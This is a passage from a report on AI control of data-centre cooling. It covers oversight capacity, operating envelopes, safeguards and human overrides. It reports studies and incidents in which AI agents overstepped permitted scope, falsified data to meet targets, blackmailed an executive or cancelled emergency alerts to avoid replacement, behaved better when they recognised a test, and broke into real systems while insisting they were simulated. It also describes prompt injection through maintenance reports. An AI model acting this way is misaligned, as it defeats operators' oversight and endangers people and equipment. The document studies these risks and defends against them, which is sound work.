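All of this requires people who know the plant, and automation gives them less practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a system does, the less ready its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI agents also wears down the skills needed to oversee them. They want developers to add pauses for thought, and employers to rotate staff and teach them to recognise fatigue.

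Most of the evidence comes from other fields, and Weinschenk acknowledges that there is little direct research on data centres. She cites a medical study in which doctors who had used AI for three months became significantly worse at detecting abnormalities without it. She also describes two incidents in March 2026, at Meta and Amazon, in which engineers acted on AI advice without checking it. At Amazon, the advice came from an outdated source and caused an outage. These incidents illustrate over-trust, but they don't show that the engineers had lost any skill.

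Many operators are already short of skilled people. Donnellan and colleagues found that 53% of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates in 2026, up from 46% a year earlier, and 28% had lost staff to competitors. The most common skills gaps were in electrical work (38%, up 13 points since 2023) and among junior and mid-level operations staff (38%), followed by operations management (35%) and mechanical work (34%). Uptime Institute's *2025 Data Center Staffing and Recruitment Survey* (2025) found the highest turnover among junior and mid-level operations staff, who would otherwise become the experienced reviewers of the 2030s.

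This shortage makes AI attractive, and 51% of operators in the 2026 survey see higher staff productivity as one of its benefits. But Weinschenk warns that recruits who learn only to follow an AI tool may never understand the whole plant. She recommends regular manual drills for staff at every level. At the 10 MW site described at the start, where software saved 1.2 MW, four hours of manual control a month would use only about $380 of extra electricity. The drills are safest when all the spare equipment is working.

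### The case for a limit on what staff must oversee

The argument for making an AI system respect oversight capacity runs as follows:

1. Some mistakes will get past the system's limits and forecasts.
2. Staff can catch some of these mistakes if they have enough time, skill and independent information.
3. The system's behaviour affects how much time and skill they need, because frequent, unfamiliar changes are harder to check than a few expected ones.
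4. When the load is too great, staff go on approving but stop checking, and neither the temperatures nor the energy bill reveals it.
5. An objective made up of energy and temperature therefore gives the system no reason to leave people time to check.

The operator has to supply that reason. A limit works better than a weight, because nobody can judge the value of a check before knowing what it would have caught. Software can enforce part of the limit with certainty by counting its own changes before it makes them. It can't enforce understanding, but operators can measure understanding by occasionally showing staff a wrong recommendation, blocked from taking effect, and recording how many notice the error.

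Such a limit should lead to fewer and larger decisions. An engineer might approve a plan to raise the water temperature from 20 to 22 °C by mid-afternoon and to reverse the change if any cold aisle passes 25 °C. The controller can then make small, gradual adjustments within the plan, so a larger decision doesn't mean a more abrupt change for the equipment. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that its agent proposes but only 3% of single requests. The gap suggests that people read the plans, though they may simply have more opinions about them.

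The system should also prefer actions that staff can predict. Suppose a familiar combination of settings saves 1,000 kWh a day and an unusual one saves 1,040 kWh. The extra 40 kWh is worth $3.20 at $80 per MWh, which pays for less than five minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour. If an unusual setting has a large benefit, like Google's cold winter water, the system should propose it on a quiet day and explain it, so that staff learn what to expect.

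Better design can reduce the number of decisions that people need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems with almost equal accuracy. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Buyers should therefore ask how much review a product needs, as well as how often it is right.

When staff are overloaded, the system should hold proven settings and postpone optional changes, while still responding to rising temperatures. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires and found that, beyond a certain point, sending the reviewer more decisions made the outcome less safe. Software can estimate the load on staff from open alarms, unanswered messages and the number of people on shift. Asking staff how confident they feel would be a poor guide, because Dissanayake and colleagues'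 participants were confident even when they were wrong.

Finally, the system should never save energy by cutting monitoring, which includes sensors and displays as well as the monitoring jobs discussed under scheduling. A 500 W monitoring server uses 0.005% of the power of a 10 MW site. Reading sensors less often saves even less energy, and a sensor that reports every five minutes could miss the whole 160 seconds in which a hall overheats.

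### If people are poor checkers

One objection to keeping human checks is that they are too unreliable. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. People caught only six of those it missed, so adding a human check would have raised that share by about half a percentage point while delaying every command.

This is a strong argument against having people approve each action, and a data centre shouldn't rely on such approval for routine settings. It's less convincing against human oversight in general, because it's based on the task people do worst. They do much better with more time and skill, as the programming study found. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

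In Yan's experiment, an AI reviewer let through about 46% of the excessive actions, slightly more than people reviewing each action did, though the difference may be due to chance. Automatic checks also work best on dangers their designers anticipated. It makes sense to let software check every action and to save people's attention for plans, exceptions and tests of whether the automatic check still works.

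### When waiting is dangerous

The other objection is that delay can cause an outage. If a hall has 160 seconds left, there isn't time for someone who is away to return and approve a second pump.

Whether the system should wait for staff to review an action depends on how the action affects the safety margin. If the action adds margin, by increasing the flow or starting a spare chiller, the system should normally act at once and let staff review it afterwards. If the action saves energy by using up margin, the system can wait, because the delay costs only money. Delaying a 0.1 MW saving for an hour, for example, costs $8.

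Some actions don't fit this division. Starting a chiller during a grid emergency adds to the site's demand, and shutting down hot servers to protect them could cut off a hospital's records. Staff can't work through such a choice in two minutes, so they have to make it beforehand, while the plant is running normally and they have time to ask the hospital. They also have to write down which actions the system should take and in what order.

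## How language-model agents act when a target conflicts with a rule

When staff decide in advance what a learned controller should do, engineers turn the decision into a number or a line of code. A language-model agent may instead receive the decision in words, so its behaviour depends on how it interprets them. If it is told to keep cold aisles below 27 °C "except during maintenance", it has to work out whether replacing a fan counts as maintenance.

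The agent can also act in more open-ended ways than a learned controller. With general software tools, it could raise an alarm threshold, write a script or edit the temperature log. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an early version of its test of repair skills, one agent ran its own code on the machine that graded it.

Some engineers want agents to respond first when software fails. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares this to automating a control system, because operations work consists of actions that keep a system healthy. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computing systems, describes the danger as a "wrong change at the wrong time" rather than a wrong answer. It proposes a design in which the agent suggests actions and separate software decides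 which to permit.

### Misunderstanding, forgetting and knowingly breaking a rule

Suppose an agent has a target of cutting a hall's cooling energy by 10% this week. Its instructions say not to raise the supply water above 22 °C without the shift engineer's approval. On Thursday it sets the water to 24 °C without approval. There are several possible reasons:

| Failure | How it could happen | What would help |
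|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The engineer wrote "carry on as planned", and the agent took this as approval | Defining approval as an entry in a particular system |
| Forgetting | The agent shortened its notes on Wednesday and left out the rule | Repeating the rule before every change |
| Knowing violation | The agent's reasoning mentions the missing approval but puts the target first | Making it acceptable to miss the target |

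A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task has to condense its earlier work and may lose information in doing so.

The temperature log would look the same in all these cases. A hard limit of 22 °C in the building management system would prevent them all, so an operator doesn't need to know the cause to protect the plant. The cause matters more for rules that software can't easily check, such as an instruction not to mislead staff.

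Engineers can look for the cause of a violation by replaying the situation in a simulator. If the agent obeys once they repeat the rule, it had probably forgotten the rule. If it obeys only when they remove the target, the target was probably the reason. If neither change helps, the agent may have misunderstood the rule. The agent's written reasoning can provide clues, but it may be incomplete or inaccurate.

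### Tests on a simulated liquid-cooling plant

*LC-Opt* reports the test closest to a data centre's cooling plant. It uses a simulation based on the Frontier supercomputer, here with five server cabinets and two cooling towers. Rules based on an industry guideline kept groups of servers between 20 and 40 °C for 77% of the time. The best learned controller did so for 96% of the time and used 13% less cooling-tower power.

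The researchers then trained language models to imitate the learned controller. The best of these ran the servers cooler on average than either the rules or the learned controller, and used less tower power. Language models that saw only a few examples did worse. So with suitable training, a language model can choose good settings in simulation. But the comparison measured only temperature and power, and didn't test what the model would do if an energy target conflicted with a written rule.

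Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Agentic LLM-Based Digital Twin for Liquid Cooling* describes using a language model to explain a learned controller's choices. The paper says that a data-centre facilities expert assessed the explanations. In one example, three groups of servers in a cabinet were at 42.3, 40.9 and 38.1 °C. The explanation described these temperatures as tolerable and said that the controller had raised the coolant setpoint to 40.95 °C to save energy. But two of the groups were already above the 40 °C bound, and coolant at almost 41 °C can't bring them back below it.

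The same explanation attributed the third group's coolant share, the largest of any group, to demand, although that group was the coolest and used the least power. The expert called the explanation incomplete because it didn't account for how the coolant was split, but agreed that the temperatures were moderate. In another example, the language model suggested moving coolant from a lightly loaded group to a busier one, and the expert approved. Explanations like these can help staff find improvements, but they are poor evidence that a controller has stayed within its limits. Ordinary software can check this by comparing the readings with the limits.

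### Tests on live computing systems

Fu and colleagues tested software-repair agents by injecting faults into running business applications and giving the agents an hour to fix each one. An attempt passed only if the service recovered and the repair was safe, lasting and within the permitted scope. In 3,000 attempts at 20 tasks, the best configuration passed 64.3% of the time.

In 448 of the 1,948 failures, the agent changed a setting the task didn't allow it to. Most of these changes were in a different part of the system from the fault. In 57 cases, the agent changed the right setting but set it outside its permitted range. These violations may not have been deliberate, because the instructions were minimal and the agents couldn't see the checks. Fu and colleagues cite another study in which coding agents with unclear instructions overstepped the limits on their actions in 56–68% of runs.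 Agents may therefore often overstep because they are guessing what they are allowed to do.

Agents also spoiled their own repairs. After applying the complete fix, they passed 70% of the time if they left the system alone and 53% if they kept making changes. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, going from the lowest to the highest more than doubled the cost but raised the pass rate only from 39% to 44%, a difference that could be due to chance. A cooling plant responds more slowly than most software, so an agent that restarts a pump would need to wait even longer before changing anything else.

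*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on continuous operation instead of single incidents. About sixty faults, many of them overlapping, hit an online service over an hour, followed by half an hour with no new ones. Every two minutes the agent restarted with only the alert history and its own saved notes. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100, and a simple set of fixed rules came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were still active.

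None of the agents attempted a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole test environment. However, up to 35% of an agent's actions were on parts of the system that the incident hadn't affected. Agents may be better at following an explicit ban than at judging what is relevant, but this is weak evidence because deleting the environment would rarely have helped them.

Some agents left users worse off than doing nothing would have, by about 50% in the worst case. The fixed rules also made the service about 11% worse. Tian and colleagues deliberately made faults arrive much faster than normal and spent less than $8 on each run, so stronger agents would probably do better in normal operation.

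### Outages that involved agents

The best-known disputed case happened at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. The Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a system that customers use. According to The Standard, the Financial Times said the tool had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon blames the interruption on misconfigured access controls, not AI, and says that any other tool or a person could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one of Amazon's 39 regions. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Decoder reports that employees described a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon denies that it happened.

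The two explanations of the December outage are compatible, because an agent may have chosen a drastic action that the access controls should have blocked. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI a "coincidence", which is hard to accept if the agent did choose the deletion. But no public evidence shows that Kiro was told not to delete things, so the outage shows the danger of giving an agent too much access, not that the agent broke a rule.

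Agents can also act too fast for anyone to intervene. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. An agent with enough access could delete the settings of a data hall's cooling controls just as quickly, although the hall would take minutes to overheat. Neither this incident nor the Amazon outage involved cooling or power equipment.

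### Tests under pressure to meet a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent can reach a target only by breaking a rule or gaming a check. In one, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial. The database contains 55 patients, but only 30 qualify, so the honest response is to invite those 30 and miss the target. One model instead described the other 25 patients' laboratory results as probable data errors and replaced them with qualifying values.

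Similarly, a data centre agent that had to save energy while keeping a hall's average temperature below 25 °C could adjust the warmest sensors to give falsely low readings.

The researchers tested 12 models, and four language models judged the results. The share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and was at least 25% for nine models. Claude's zero violations in 40 scenarios is a good result, but the study's statistical upper bound for its failure rate across such scenarios is 8.8%.

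Each scenario came in two versions. One told the agent that it must achieve the result, and the other only described the result as desirable. In 109 cases a model broke the rules in both versions, in 50 only under the direct order, and in 30 only under the softer wording. Operators therefore can't solve the problem just by wording targets more gently. Both versions kept the target, so the comparison doesn't show how the models would behave without one.

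Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own violations, to find out whether it understood what it had done. Overall, the models rated 83% of these runs as unethical, which suggests that most violations didn't come from ignorance of the rule. It doesn't prove that the models had the rule in mind when they acted, because being asked to judge an action draws attention to the rule. The researchers think that a strong focus on the target sometimes keeps an agent from recalling the relevant rules.

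The models' behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. They manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission but in only 4.5% when applying to renew a research grant, although the two tasks were technically almost the same. A model that behaves well when managing a budget may therefore behave differently when managing a cooling plant. Newer versions weren't reliably safer. Violation rates fell in five model families and rose in four, with an increase from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5.

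These rates don't predict how often agents break rules at work, since every scenario contained a conflict and most had an obvious way to cheat. Only five of the 40 scenarios concerned logistics or industry, and no person checked the judges' scores. But the study is good evidence that a written rule alone may not stop an agent from cheating when it can't reach its target honestly.

### The emergency in the server room

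In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models would harm the company that deployed them, a risk it calls agentic misalignment. In the main experiments, 16 models played an email agent at a fictional company. The agent learned that an executive planned to replace it with a model that had different goals, and found emails revealing that the executive was having an affair. Several models blackmailed the executive over the affair in most runs, at rates of up to 96%.

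In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and an automatic alert had gone to the emergency services. The agent could cancel alerts, but its instructions said to do so only when certain that an alert was false. Cancelling this one would let the executive die and prevent the replacement.

Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times for each model and reported results for ten models, excluding any that cancelled alerts in more than 1% of runs when the scenario gave them no reason to let the executive die. Cancellation rates ranged from about zero for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 94% for DeepSeek-R1, and seven of the ten models cancelled the alert in more than half their runs.

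The main objection is that the scenario was contrived. Anthropic itself calls it "extremely contrived", and Willison, a software developer, makes the same criticism. The researchers deliberately closed off the harmless alternatives, for instance by implying in the blackmail scenario that the agent couldn't reach the rest of the board. They say that models generally preferred ethical ways to reach their goals when these were available. They knew of no case of this harmful behaviour in real use.

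The objection is a good reason not to treat 94% as the chance of an agent killing someone in a data centre, but a less convincing reason to ignore the study. LawAI calls the results "indicative" because a conflict of goals was enough to produce harmful behaviour. The study also tested explicit instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, a safeguard that many operators might rely on. With Claude Opus 4, these instructions cut blackmail from 96% to 37% and leaks of confidential documents from 96% to 75%.

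The models may also have treated the scenarios as tests. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the blackmail scenario was real, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it described the scenario as real and 6.5% of those in which it described it as a test. If models behave better when they identify a scenario as a test, good behaviour in tests may overstate how well they behave in real use.

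A data centre can avoid the server-room case by giving the agent no way to cancel emergency alerts. The operator then doesn't need to know which models would misuse the ability to cancel them.

### Agents that discounted evidence of real surroundings

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' task was to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it.

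In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they weren't.

Anthropic at first largely believed such statements, but further experiments changed its view. When it showed fresh copies of the model individual outputs from the incident, without the task's history, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic also edited the record to make the real surroundings clearer. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but generally still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

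Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that a company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it to. This looks more like a misunderstanding that clearer instructions could reduce, although attacking without checking was still reckless.

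In a simulation of the incident involving Mythos 5, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack and additional safeguards are in place. That is plausible, but Anthropic is judging its own products, and its testing before release did not reveal the problem. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

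Biased reasoning can also occur without a cyberattack. In a business simulation, another Claude model talked itself into fixing prices, which it had earlier called unethical. In a cooling plant, an agent close to its energy target might dismiss a 33 °C reading as a sensor fault because accepting it would mean using more energy for cooling. An agent that had practised in a digital twin might also treat the real plant as another simulation.

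Anthropic's experiment suggests checking for this with a second model that has no energy target and judges the same readings without seeing the agent's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning matters because one of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident after reading the model's claims that nothing was real.

### Applying the results to routine cooling

Most cooling decisions involve no conflict between a target and a rule, so the rates in these tests are a poor guide to how often an agent would break a rule on an ordinary day. That also depends on how often conflicts arise. Suppose an agent makes 288 decisions a day and breaks the rule in 25% of conflicts. If one decision in 1,000 involves a conflict, the agent breaks a rule about once every two weeks. If one in 100,000 does, the agent breaks a rule about once every four years. None of the tests measures how often conflicts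 arise in a real plant, and a more ambitious energy target would make them more common.

The operator can reduce the pressure by choosing targets that the plant can meet within its rules and by telling the agent to report any target it can't meet. Reporting should help, given how models behaved when they had honest alternatives, but the studies above did not test it in a cooling plant.

An operator can also test its own agent in a digital twin. The test should use the plant's real rules and include situations where obeying them means missing the target. For example, a heatwave could make the weekly energy goal impossible, or a sensor that limits savings could start reading high. Running each situation with and without the target would show whether the target causes violations. Sixty independent runs without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, that the agent breaks the rule in fewer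 than 5% of such cases.

The result would apply only to that model with those instructions and tools, so the operator should repeat the test whenever any of them changes. Even then, a 5% failure rate is far too high for a rule that protects people or prevents an outage. Software outside the agent should enforce such rules as hard limits wherever it can.

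## How much authority to delegate, and how to take it back

Software can block a forbidden action only if someone has specified what the AI system may do. Delegated authority is the power to act without asking permission. To define it fully, an operator must state what the system may change, by how much, how fast, for how long, and how easily staff can reverse the result.

"Let the AI manage the chilled water" specifies only what the AI controls. A fuller version might let it set the supply water between 18 and 22 °C until Friday evening, warming it by at most 0.1 °C every five minutes, as long as the plant can return to 18 °C within 20 minutes. The limit on speed gives staff time to notice the water warming before it reaches 22 °C, and the end date stops a permission meant for a mild week from still applying in a heatwave.

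Limits on single settings can miss the effect of changing several at once. Suppose servers put 1 MW of heat into water that flows at 40 kg/s, enters at 20 °C and leaves at 26 °C. The returning water must stay below 29 °C. Either warming the supply by 2 °C or cutting the flow by a quarter raises the return temperature to 28 °C, but doing both raises it to 30 °C. The operator therefore has to limit the return temperature as well as each setting.

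### A sample operating envelope

The operating envelope is the set of actions the system may take without asking, and the ranges within which it may take them. This invented example is for a plant with three chillers, two of which can carry the full load.

| Authority | What the system may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Act freely | Set the supply water between 18 and 22 °C and the fans between 60% and 100% | In five minutes, at most 0.1 °C warmer or 1 °C colder; return water below 29 °C |
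| Act and report | Start the spare chiller or a pump; ask the job scheduler to hold back flexible work | Alert the shift engineer within a minute |
| Ask first | Stop a chiller; set the water between 22 and 24 °C; do anything this table doesn't list | Approval covers one action and lapses after eight hours, or at once if a spare fails |
| Never act | Change alarms, sensor calibration, fire detection, breaker settings, logs or this table | The AI system has no login or connection that would let it |

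The water is allowed to cool ten times as fast as it warms. Warming it from 18 to 22 °C takes at least 3 hours 20 minutes, which gives staff time to notice a mistake, while cooling it again takes 20 minutes. The rule-based controller in *LC-Opt* also cools faster than it warms. Every few minutes, it warms the coolant by 0.1 °C if no server cabinet needs more cooling, but if two cabinets are critically hot, it cools the coolant by 1.8 °C in one step.

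Requiring approval for every unlisted action matters most for language-model agents, because nobody can list everything they might try. The range of actions an agent can take without approval should also shrink when the plant loses spare capacity. If one chiller is out for repair, for example, the highest water temperature the agent can choose on its own might fall to 20 °C. The building management system should make that change itself, using signals from the equipment, because the AI system may not know that the chiller is unavailable.

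Most operators wouldn't grant even the authority in the first row. In the 2026 survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 31% said they would let a properly trained AI system adjust equipment within set ranges, down from 35% in 2025. 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment, up from 14%. Another 9% would allow none of the uses listed, up from 6%. About 600 operators answered each year, so the first two changes could be due to chance.

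The survey didn't specify the type of AI. Donnellan and colleagues think reports of AI errors in other businesses made operators cautious, and they expect opinions to change as operators gain first-hand experience. The figures therefore measure operators' reluctance, but they are weak evidence about how safe a well-limited cooling controller would be.

### Google's eight safeguards

Google's 2018 cooling system has eight safeguards, although Gamble and Gao describe most of them in a single line:

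1. The AI system estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence, much as BCOOLER does with its uncertainty allowance.
2. The AI system checks its chosen actions against limits that operators have set, and the on-site control system checks them again against its own limits.
3. The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication. This probably lets the plant detect a lost connection instead of holding settings that suited the weather an hour ago.
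4. Continuous monitoring looks for breaches of the safety limits. It can catch an action that passed both checks but had an unexpected effect.
5. After a breach, the plant automatically moves to a neutral state without waiting for a person.
6. The transfer is smooth. If the fallback controller wants water at 18 °C and the plant is running at 22 °C, an abrupt switch could start several machines at once.
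7. The ordinary control rules remain available as a backup, so the plant still has a working controller when the AI system is off.
8. Staff can override the AI system at any time, and their commands take precedence.

To switch off the AI system safely, operators need something else to keep the pumps and chillers running, because the servers still need cooling. The neutral state therefore can't mean stopping everything, as it might for a factory robot.

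### Why cut-outs should be on site and independent

If the cloud software crashes, sends nonsense or comes under an attacker's control, the on-site checks and backup rules still work, but the confidence estimate and the AI system's own list of limits may not. Gamble and Gao don't say where the continuous monitoring runs. If it shares software with the AI system, one fault could disable both.

An emergency cut-out should have its own temperature sensor and power supply and a direct connection to the equipment it controls. The AI system should not be able to change the cut-out's threshold. The off switch for the AI system also has to be independent of the systems the AI manages. Otherwise it would have the same weakness as engineers' diagnostic tools during Google's 2019 network outage, which relied on the network that had failed.

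A thermostat has to start the spare pump as soon as the temperature rises, whether or not the on-site controls are still receiving instructions. A separate timer that detects lost contact works for a broken connection, but it can act too late to prevent overheating. If the controls expect new instructions every five minutes and take over after two missed messages, a hall that is 160 seconds from overheating will overheat long before the ten minutes are up.

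### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

Nine security agencies from seven countries wrote CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, including building management systems. The guidance is voluntary. Its main advice for a cooling plant is to:

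- consider first whether an established tool would do the job
- limit active control by AI without a human in the loop
- make sure every process that uses AI can return to conventional automation or manual control
- set thresholds of performance and safety below which the plant stops using AI
- send data out of the control network without giving the AI system a permanent way in

The agencies also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. They place most uses of language models in business networks, where the models work on exported data, and most uses of predictive models closer to the equipment.

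Google's design only partly fits this advice. It has conventional rules to fall back on, but it acts every five minutes without approval and sends instructions from the cloud into the plant. The advice on human approval rests on expert judgement rather than a trial comparing the two approaches. An operator can reasonably apply it by having people approve the envelope and any exceptions. To address the cloud connection, the operator can run the controller on site, or have the building management system fetch a short list of numbers and reject anything else.

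*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies produced and the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber security adviser, published, covers AI agents in general. It advises putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency gains until security practices and standards mature, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. It also calls for human approval wherever errors would have serious consequences, which supports the "ask first" row.

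### Hijacked agents and false sensor readings

An attacker can sometimes control a language-model agent by hiding instructions in text it reads, a method called prompt injection. For example, a contractor's maintenance report could include an instruction to stop two chillers. If the agent that reads these reports also controls equipment, anyone who can submit a report may be able to operate that equipment through the agent.

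The threat from attackers is growing. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous US incidents in which attackers used AI agents to speed up break-ins, including at critical infrastructure organisations. The attackers still use familiar methods and exploit familiar weaknesses, so CISA recommends familiar defences, such as exposing fewer systems to the internet and giving each account only the permissions it needs.

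An operator can test an envelope by assuming that an attacker controls the agent and uses every permission at once. Under the sample envelope, the attacker could warm the water to 22 °C and slow the fans to 60%, but couldn't stop a chiller or silence an alarm. If the hall would overheat then, the free ranges are too wide. The same test covers an agent that breaks its written rules without an attacker.

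A false sensor reading can defeat several safeguards at once. If the sensor reports 24 °C when the aisle is 33 °C, the AI system, the on-site check and the fallback controller may all make the same mistake. CISA suggests teaching staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings and their own senses. A thermostat with its own sensor provides a similar check when nobody is in the hall.

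A falsely high reading can also do damage by triggering an emergency shutdown, so even actions that look safe need limits. Starting a spare pump on one high reading does little harm if the reading is wrong, but shutting down a whole hall should require agreement between sensors that don't share wiring or software.

### Promotion in stages

LC-Opt sets out a four-stage path from simulation to a working plant. It doesn't specify what evidence should justify moving to each new stage, so the last column of this table lists some suggestions.

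| Stage | What happens | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Engineers train the controller and build software that blocks unsafe actions | It stays within limits through a year of weather and each single equipment failure, in a separately built model |
| Physical test rig | The controller runs a small liquid-cooling system | Temperatures match forecasts, and the fallback takes over when engineers cut the connection |
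| Shadow mode | The controller reads live data, but its decisions are only logged | Engineers can explain every large disagreement with the existing controls, including on hot days |
| Limited control | Staff supervise while it runs some non-critical equipment | Staff have practised taking back control, and the savings don't come from lost margin |

This staged approach is still a plan. LC-Opt provides the simulation for the first stage and describes the physical rig as the next step. In an Uptime Institute briefing, *Agentic AI shows promise — but also carries risk*, O'Brien (2025) also expects language-model agents to need extensive testing away from live equipment.

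Shadow mode is safe because the plant never carries out the decisions, but for the same reason it can't show how their effects build up. Suppose the old controls hold the water at 20 °C and the new controller proposes raising it by 0.1 °C every five minutes. The log shows a harmless difference of 0.1 °C all month. Once the new controller takes over, each change adds to the last, and the water reaches 22 °C in 100 minutes. LC-Opt's learned cooling-tower controller also chooses changes to a setpoint, so engineers would need to test it for this problem in simulation.

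Giving a learned controller part of the cooling plant may be more dangerous than giving it the whole plant or none of it. In LC-Opt's simulations, the best learned controller kept server temperatures in range more often than the rules did. But a version that controlled only the coolant's temperature and flow, and not the valves that divide it between servers, kept temperatures in range 65% of the time, against 77% for the rules. With another learning method, a version that ran only the cooling towers did so 45% of the time. Each new division of control therefore needs its own tests.

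A controller trained on five cabinets beat rule-based control on larger simulated plants, with 10 to 25 cabinets, without retraining. But its time in range varied from 86% to 96%, and with 15 cabinets it used 2% more cooling tower power than rule-based control. An operator shouldn't assume that a result from one hall will hold in another.

Promotion should depend on the conditions the system has handled, not just on how long it has run. The system should go back to shadow mode when it gets a new model, a sensor is recalibrated or denser servers are installed, and stay there until engineers have repeated the relevant tests. In the QCon AI abstract, Microsoft's engineer describes "graduated autonomy" for repair agents and promises to explain how to measure whether an agent should have more of it. This is hard to measure in language-model agents because they may behave better when they recognise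 a test.

### An override that the system predicts will overheat the hall

Suppose an engineer orders a pump to stop, and the AI system predicts that the hall will pass its 35 °C limit in 12 minutes. The system should obey at once and warn the engineer, stating the expected temperature and the time left.

The system should obey an engineer's override even when it predicts a bad result, mainly because the engineer may know something the sensors can't detect, such as that a technician has a hand near the pump. The prediction may also be wrong. People tend to use overrides when something unusual is happening, which is also when a model trained on ordinary days is least reliable. If the system could refuse overrides whenever it was confident, it would also refuse when it was confident but wrong. Staff who couldn't rely on the override might cut power to the controller instead, which is a cruder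 way to regain control.

Obeying also means not working around the order. Speeding up a second pump on the same pipe, for example, could endanger the technician the engineer was protecting. The system should leave nearby equipment alone and propose other ways to keep the hall cool, such as asking the scheduler to reduce the computing load.

The strongest objection is that the system may usually be right. Suppose it predicts that ten overrides will each overheat a hall, and nine of those predictions are correct. If its warnings persuade engineers to withdraw six of the nine harmful overrides, three halls still overheat, whereas refusing all ten orders would have saved them. People sometimes make cooling failures worse, as the first repair attempts did in the CME outage. In LC-Opt's simulations, handing control back to the rules would usually have worsened temperatures.

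This argument supports blocking some human commands, but not letting the AI system decide which ones. Industrial plants already use interlocks, fixed controls that prevent dangerous combinations of actions. If an operator never wants one person to stop the last working pump, the building management system can require a second person to confirm the order. Staff can learn and test that rule in advance, which they can't do with a refusal that depends on a forecast.

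The tenth case still matters because refusing it could injure someone, while obeying the other nine usually interrupts service, since servers shut themselves down when they get too hot. Where an outage could also injure people, as in a hospital, the operator should put more effort into interlocks and spare cooling. In both settings, the order to return the plant to its fallback controller should always work immediately.

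### A handover in a heatwave

AI control is more likely to fail in a heatwave, when forecasts are less certain, equipment runs near its maximum and the system is more likely to have no permitted action available. Staff could therefore have to take over when the data centre is hardest to run, with little practice because the work has been automated.

In a survey that The IT Nerd (2026) covered in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. This suggests that manual control is a weak backup in many industries, though the survey wasn't about data centres and a cooling emergency usually lasts less than 48 hours.

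Control of the plant should return first to its fallback controller, with staff supervising. That works only if the fallback can recover from the conditions the AI system leaves behind. Suppose that in a heatwave the fallback takes ten minutes to restore enough cooling, and the hall warms by 0.4 °C a minute until then, a rise of 4 °C after the handover. If the limit is 32 °C, the AI system must never run the hall above 28 °C on such a day, even if it could safely hold 30 °C while in control.

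It may be better to hand control to staff early, on the morning of a forecast heatwave, while the plant still has margin and the day shift is arriving. This probably gives up little energy saving, because BCOOLER saved the least energy on hot days with a high load. The AI system can keep running in shadow mode and advise staff. At handover it should tell them which equipment is out of service, which settings it has changed recently and how long the hall could run without cooling before it overheats.

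A learned controller might handle extreme heat better than the rule-based fallback, so handing over early would reduce safety. Tests in a digital twin can help determine whether this is true for a particular plant. But a much worse fallback is a larger problem, because the AI system could still fail on a hot day. The remedy is to improve the fallback and use it regularly. The BCOOLER trials kept the old controls in use as a side effect, because the two controllers alternated daily.

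O'Brien suggests that AI control could take over tasks where skilled staff are unavailable. Sites that lack such staff may benefit most on ordinary days, but they also have the fewest people who can cope when the AI fails. Before reducing staffing because of an AI system, an operator should show that the remaining team and the fallback can run the plant under worst-case conditions.
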